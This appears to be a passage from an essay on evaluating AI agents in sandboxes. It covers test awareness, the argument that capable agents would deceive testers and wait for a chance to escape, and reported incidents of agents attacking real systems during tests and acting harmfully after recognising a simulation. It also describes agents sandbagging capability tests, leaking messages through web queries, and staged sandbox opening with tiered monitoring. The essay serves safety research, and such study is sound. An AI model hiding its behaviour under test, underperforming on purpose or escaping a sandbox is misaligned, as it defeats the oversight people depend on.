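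*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that when models behave differently under test, researchers should narrow their claims rather than discard the results. For example, a test can support the claim that an agent did not steal in a simulation it recognised, but the broader claim that the agent does not steal would need evidence from settings it took to be real.

### Dangerous or uninformative

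A more capable agent that recognises a test might deliberately exploit that knowledge. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that an agent that plans over long periods to achieve a goal has an incentive to deceive people and evade their control if they might otherwise stop it.

A test that gives a sufficiently capable planning agent a real chance to escape is dangerous. If the test gives it no such chance and the agent can tell, its best plan is to behave well and wait for a better opportunity, so it would pass whether or not it was safe. Cohen and colleagues conclude that tests are unlikely to reveal the dangerous tendencies of such agents. They propose banning developers from building them and having governments strictly control the resources needed to do so.

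Probability gives "uninformative" an exact meaning. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent is dangerous, safe agents always pass, and the test exposes a share d of dangerous agents. After a pass, the chance that the agent is dangerous is:

0.1(1 − d) / (0.1(1 − d) + 0.9)

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If a test exposes half of dangerous agents, passing it lowers that chance to about 5.3%. If the test exposes none, the chance stays at 10% however many times the agent passes.

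d can be close to zero only if the agent has a lasting goal that human control would obstruct, recognises tests reliably, and gives up what it could gain now for a better chance later. The danger also depends on whether the agent could defeat the sandbox if it tried.

Today's agents only partly meet these conditions. They recognise tests much better than chance but still make many mistakes. Most take their goals from a prompt, and many lose track of them when their notes run out or become distorted. A plan to behave well until after release would also have to survive from one test to the next. Since most tests start with an empty memory, the tendency to behave this way would have to be in the model's weights. Training could produce it, much as selection did in Avida.

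The agents in the summer's incidents attacked real systems during tests instead of holding back, which revealed a great deal about them. OpenAI's test was therefore both dangerous and informative. Anthropic's later simulation of a faulty test is better evidence against the dilemma, because Mythos 5 had no access to any real target and still behaved badly in most of its runs. Anthropic's newer models are a harder case, because they took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation.

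None of this refutes Cohen and colleagues, whose argument is about agents more capable than these. The arrival of such agents could also be hard to notice. If a future model stopped misbehaving in tests, it could be safer or just better at recognising tests. Developers would need other evidence to tell which, such as whether its behaviour changes under steering. A ban has a similar difficulty, because regulators must decide which agents are "sufficiently capable", and an agent may deliberately do badly on capability tests.

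### What closed tests can still establish

The arguments about time, rarity and scale weaken the evidence from a test much more when no emergent behaviour appeared than when some did. A single well-documented case shows that the behaviour can occur, even if it is rare and the setting was artificial. Researchers still have to rule out that the prompt suggested the behaviour. The agent may also have believed that nothing in the test was real, which limits what they can conclude about its behaviour elsewhere.

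Closed tests are good for comparisons. If agents recognise both versions of an experiment as tests, that recognition alone can't explain why they behave differently in the two. The difference may still be larger or smaller outside the sandbox, because recognising a test can make agents respond more or less strongly to whatever the researchers changed.

Sheth and colleagues point out that comparisons become harder as systems become more open-ended, because a small early change can affect everything that follows. Two copies of a town may diverge by chance even if the change being tested has no effect, so researchers need to run each version many times. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in some behaviour from 10% of runs to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 62 runs of each version. That is affordable for short conversations but expensive for towns that run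 for weeks.

### Opening a sandbox by stages

A sandbox can be partly open. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of digital markets where agents trade with one another. They call its boundary permeable to the extent that events on one side can affect the other. They expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people design something else.

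They also argue that a fully sealed economy would be useless, because agents are only valuable if they deal with people and ordinary businesses. They therefore suggest partial barriers. For example, agents could trade in their own currency and exchange it for ordinary money only under rules that include some human oversight. This would make a crash in the agents' market less likely to spread. In higher-risk sectors, regulators might require tests in a sealed sandbox before agents enter a permeable one.

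This proposal is about markets, but researchers could open an experiment in the same gradual way. One possible order is:

| Stage | What the researchers open | What they could learn | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Nothing | Which behaviours are possible, and what makes them more common | All contact with the outside |
| Incoming information | Stored web pages and news | Whether new material leads to new behaviour | Anything the agents send out |
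| Company | Other developers' agents, then volunteers | Whether conduct depends on who else is present | Contact with people who have not agreed to take part |
| Small real effects | Purchases or messages within tight limits | Whether conduct changes when actions have consequences | Spending, speed and actions that cannot be undone |

If the researchers change one thing at a time and behaviour changes, they have a good idea of the cause. Project Vend had some features of the last two stages, since Claudius dealt with real customers but needed a person to make purchases. However, Anthropic did not change one thing at a time.

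Rare behaviour can still be missed when a sandbox is opened in stages. A thousand clean runs with stored web pages do not test how an agent behaves with volunteers, so the count of clean runs starts again at each stage. The first runs after each opening should therefore be few, short and closely watched. The second stage uses stored pages because an agent reading the live web could send a message out in a web address or search query.

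A developer also controls only its own sandbox. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the permeability of an agent economy results from many people's choices, and no single organisation can set it. A company that spends a year opening its sandbox may still release its agent into a market full of agents that nobody tested this way.

Sheth and colleagues recommend monitoring agents at every step, using monitors that need little compute to check everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable monitors or to people. They also suggest limiting how much an agent's output can change between steps, so that people can keep up. In their view, improving any two of speed, novelty and safety in an open-ended system unavoidably worsens the third. They infer this from the nature of open-ended search and do not measure it. However, a faster monitor might improve safety without slowing the agent or limiting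 what it tries.

In response to the idea that groups of agents may learn to regulate themselves, they write that coordination is not evidence of safety. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had rules, vetoes and a division of labour, and used them to organise the attack.

Others object that too much caution would slow useful discoveries. Sheth and colleagues reply that they do not want broad limits on development. But a limit on novelty would suppress some of the behaviour that researchers are trying to find. Researchers could leave the limit off while the sandbox is sealed and apply it as they open the sandbox, when an unexpected action could start to affect other people.
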